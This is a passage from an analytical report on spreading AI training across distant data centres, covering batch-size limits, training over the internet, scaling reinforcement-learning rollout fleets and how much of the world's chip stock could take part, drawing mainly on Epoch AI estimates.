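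The weakest part of the design is the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. Epoch AI extrapolated it from a 2025 study by Bergsma and colleagues, in which the critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, the same rule gives about 95 million tokens per batch, not far above the 63 million that DeepSeek used. But the new run would have 135 times as much data, and Merrill and colleagues' measurements levelled off at 17 million tokens.

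With smaller batches, the run would need more exchanges, each as long as before:

| Tokens per batch | Updates | Computing time per update | Length of the run if chips wait during exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds | 105 days |
| 63 million | 32 million | 0.27 seconds | 181 days |
| 17 million | 118 million | 0.07 seconds | about 400 days |

With 17 million tokens per batch, even a single campus could not use the 3.7 million chips well, because each chip would receive fewer than five tokens. So if the extrapolation is wrong, the main problem is the size of the run rather than the distance between the sites.

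#### What this means for the claim about rollouts

Epoch AI chose pretraining as the worst case and expects that much of such a cluster's computing power would go to rollouts and synthetic data, which are easier to divide. If pretraining works on such a cluster, rollouts are not the only work that can be spread over distant sites. There is some practical evidence that training can be spread out. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

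The difference that remains is in the kind of connection. Sending a full copy of the 72-trillion-weight model to a generating site every 20 minutes would take about 1 terabit per second, roughly a six-thousandth of the capacity in Epoch AI's design. If the trainer sent only changed weights and saved a further factor of 100, 10 gigabits per second would be enough, which is an ordinary business connection. Spreading out pretraining requires a company that can lay its own fibre across several states. Rollouts can also use sites that nobody planned as a single system, provided each can hold the model. (This one would fill the memory of 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks before a single rollout began.)

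### Why companies still prefer large campuses

Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to spread a training run across several sites only when they run short of power. Spreading a run out adds long network links that can fail, and makes it harder to save the run's state, schedule its work and keep the sites synchronized. A company would also need permits and skilled workers in many places. Large campuses are also more flexible, because they can use training methods designed for distant sites, while a future method that needs constant communication might work only on a single campus.

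Smaller sites are easier to connect to the grid. Requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process in the US, and electricity companies are wary of building for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. A study by Norris and colleagues, which Epoch AI cites, found 76 gigawatts of spare capacity on the US grid for data centres willing to cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. Sites that generate rollouts are well suited to this, because one that switches off for an hour delays only its own rollouts. Because of these advantages, Epoch AI expects clusters above ten gigawatts to be spread across sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

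Companies are still concentrating their chips. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 3.3-fold a year, somewhat faster than recent growth in the world's total.

### Training over the ordinary internet

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a looser arrangement, in which many owners of small data centres or home computers contribute to one training run. It examines whether the method could work at the scale of leading models and whether anyone could gather enough chips.

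Without special methods, home internet connections would be too slow for training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, exchanging full gradients would take eight days per update, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

Several methods, including DiLoCo, reduce the traffic. Prime Intellect pretrained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, over the internet using 6 × 10²² operations. The machines made 100 updates between exchanges and sent each number in eight bits. Epoch AI calculates that halving the precision and sending only a quarter of the numbers would allow a model eight times as large, and therefore 64 times as much training compute. Overlapping the exchanges with computation could add another factor of four.

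Together these steps lead to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, only 3% of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. By the same simple scaling, exchanging updates a fifth as often, as in the original DiLoCo experiments, could close most of that gap. Epoch AI's conclusion that training at frontier scale is feasible thus depends on combining several methods that nobody has yet combined in a run of that size. These methods also make training less efficient. In one set of experiments, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, a run would need six times as many operations to produce the same model.

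#### Whether anyone could gather the chips

The largest training runs conducted over the internet have used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models. Their compute has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Counting from December 2025, that would be the middle of 2031.

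Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last so long, because volunteers and small investors have only so many chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The machines behind Bitcoin cost roughly $30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as today.

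The lower end of that range looks generous for the largest network. Covenant AI's Templar already sustains 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so it would need to grow less than threefold to match Folding@home and about 400-fold to match the Bitcoin-sized data centre. Folding@home's figure is also for raw operations on a different kind of problem, and isn't adjusted for the lower utilisation of AI training.

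Epoch AI expects the rapid growth to last another three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, they would by then be about 90 times as large as Grok 4's, and internet runs would still be 15 times smaller than frontier runs. This supports Epoch AI's forecast that internet runs will not reach the frontier this decade. The gap could be narrower if frontier runs grow more slowly, as the reported size of most Claude models released in 2026 suggests they might.

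For rollouts, the second question matters most, because reinforcement learning already works over much slower links than pretraining does. Even so, Prime Intellect, the company with the most experience of using volunteers' chips, trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor to INTELLECT-2, on a centralised cluster. It evidently found this easier when it wanted a stronger model.

### A fleet ten or a hundred times the size of Beam's

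A company with many data centres could gather far more chips than volunteers can, but a training run might not be able to use them all. Beam's generator had up to 8,576 chips and 110,000 rollouts in progress. The cap on useful rollouts in progress, calculated earlier, was 328,000 for a batch of 8,192, a permitted lag of 16 and an acceptance rate of 0.4. This cap rises in proportion to the batch size and the lag.

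| | Ten times Beam's fleet | A hundred times Beam's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Generator chips | 86,000 | 858,000 |
| Rollouts in progress, at 13 per chip | 1.1 million | 11 million |
| Compared with the cap | 3.4 times | 34 times |
| Batch size needed, if only that grows | 27,500 | 275,000 |
| Permitted lag needed, if only that grows | 54 updates | 537 updates |
| Separate runs needed, if only their number grows | 4 | 34 |

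The tenfold fleet looks usable. A batch of 27,500 is close to the critical batch size that Li and colleagues' experiments imply, so it would waste some data but still save many updates. Researchers have already used one method to train a model on tool-use tasks with a lag of 64, and developers train and merge a dozen specialist models.

For a hundredfold increase, none of the three is enough alone. If the critical batch size is 30,000, increasing the batch from 27,500 to 275,000 would take ten times as many chips but cut the remaining updates by only 47%. A lag of 537 is far larger than any in the published experiments, and under the collapse law for ordinary GRPO, it would require such a low learning rate that the model would learn no faster. Thirty-four specialists could keep the chips busy, but they would need 34 sufficiently different subjects, with tasks and graders for each.

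A combination is more plausible. With a batch of 16,384 and a lag of 64, each run could have 2.6 million rollouts in progress, so five runs would occupy the hundredfold fleet. Developers have tried each of these values, but only separately and on much smaller models.

Pooling generators on this scale would still require large campuses, because the trainers would have to grow too. If the tasks and the acceptance rate stayed the same, a hundred times as many rollouts would need a hundred times Beam's trainer, or about 192,000 chips. Each of these chips does 8-bit arithmetic about as fast as 2.5 of Nvidia's H100s, so the trainers would equal about 480,000 H100s. The largest data centre in the world had the equivalent of 300,000 in June 2025. Five separate runs could put their trainers in five places, but each trainer would still be 20 times the size of Beam's and need fast links between its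 chips.

These results depend heavily on how many rollouts each chip handles. Epoch AI calculates that when one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks serves the open model Kimi K2.6, throughput rises until the rack is handling about 870 simultaneous requests with 8,000 input tokens each, or 12 per chip. With 25,000 input tokens each, the limit is 130 requests, or fewer than two per chip. At that rate, the tenfold fleet would fit within a single run, and the hundredfold fleet would exceed the cap by a factor of less than five. Agents with long histories can therefore occupy many more chips for the same number of rollouts, partly because each chip produces less.

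Stragglers lower the cap. If the longest rollouts take ten times as long as the average and the trainer accepts them all, the cap falls to about 33,000, below what Beam ran. To use a larger fleet, an operator would have to set deadlines, as Beam did, or divide the work among more runs.

### How many of the world's chips could help

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, or 20 million "H100 equivalents". Because installation takes time, only 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were probably running.

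The stock has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Starting from the roughly 4 million sold in the last quarter of 2025, that pace would bring the total to about 49 million by the end of 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports 2.6-fold annual growth in total computing capacity, which would give 52 million. Allowing for the same installation delays, 30 to 40 million would be running.

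Beam's generator was equivalent to about 21,000 H100s. A fleet ten times that size would use 0.6% of 35 million running H100 equivalents. A fleet a hundred times that size, or 2.1 million H100 equivalents, would use 6% and exceed the entire computing capacity of any leading laboratory at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the most, with about 1.7 million by Epoch AI's median estimate.

#### Older chips

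Chips as old as the A100 would add little computing power. Epoch AI's sales table shows that Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, but together they have the computing power of only 280,000 H100s, less than 1% of the current stock. Nvidia had sold far more H100s and similar H200s by the end of 2024, 3.6 million in total. These may now be starting to leave frontier training, since the H100 came out in 2022 and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

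Many older machines also lack the memory for large models. A server with eight A100s has 320 or 640 GB, depending on the version, while one of Nvidia's GB200 racks has 13.4 TB. Only the 640 GB version could hold a Kimi-sized model with four-bit weights, which takes up 500 GB, and it would have little space left for long rollouts. Neither version could hold Beam's 16-bit weights, which take up 1 TB.

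Counting arithmetic speed alone overstates how much older chips can contribute. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Chips from before that year therefore provide 38% of the arithmetic but only 22% of the capacity for agents.

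#### Chips that already have work

Most running chips are already in use. The five best-supplied laboratories used about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, probably less than half of those running. Other companies used the rest to recommend videos and advertisements, generate images, serve open models and do many other things. Idle chips also seem to be becoming scarcer. The hourly price of a GPU rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and the number of tokens that users request has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them has been growing 3.4-fold.

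Chips that serve customers have quiet hours. If an average of a quarter of the computing power that OpenAI devoted to serving customers in 2025 was free over the day, the spare capacity would have been about 220,000 H100 equivalents, enough to run ten generators the size of Beam's. But the free time would come in blocks of a few hours, and any rollout still in progress when customer demand rose again would have to pause, move to other chips or start again.

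#### Slow links

If the trainer sends only the weights that changed, few professional data centres have links too slow to take part. But a home connection of 100 megabits per second would need 22 hours to download the first full copy of a 1 TB model, and 13 minutes for each update even if updates are a hundredth of that size. Slow links therefore rule out many homes that have enough memory.

#### The usable share

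The share of chips that remains depends mostly on how long chips sit idle, and Epoch AI says only that a significant fraction of the world's chips could be idle for long periods. Suppose that half of the 35 million running H100 equivalents are in places with enough memory and fast enough links. If a tenth of their time is free, the usable pool is about 1.75 million, or 5% of the total and about 80 times Beam's generator. If only a fiftieth is free, it is 350,000, or 1% of the total and 16 times Beam's generator. Both shares of idle time are assumptions, but a fleet ten times the size of Beam's generator would need only a little idle time, while one a hundred times the size would probably require companies to buy chips for the purpose or take them from other work.

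Few organisations could assemble such a pool. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China. The largest pools are therefore likely to be a single company's own data centres or capacity rented from a few cloud providers, with volunteers contributing much less. Even so, rules that assume training happens at one large site fit this kind of work less well, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue more generally in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.
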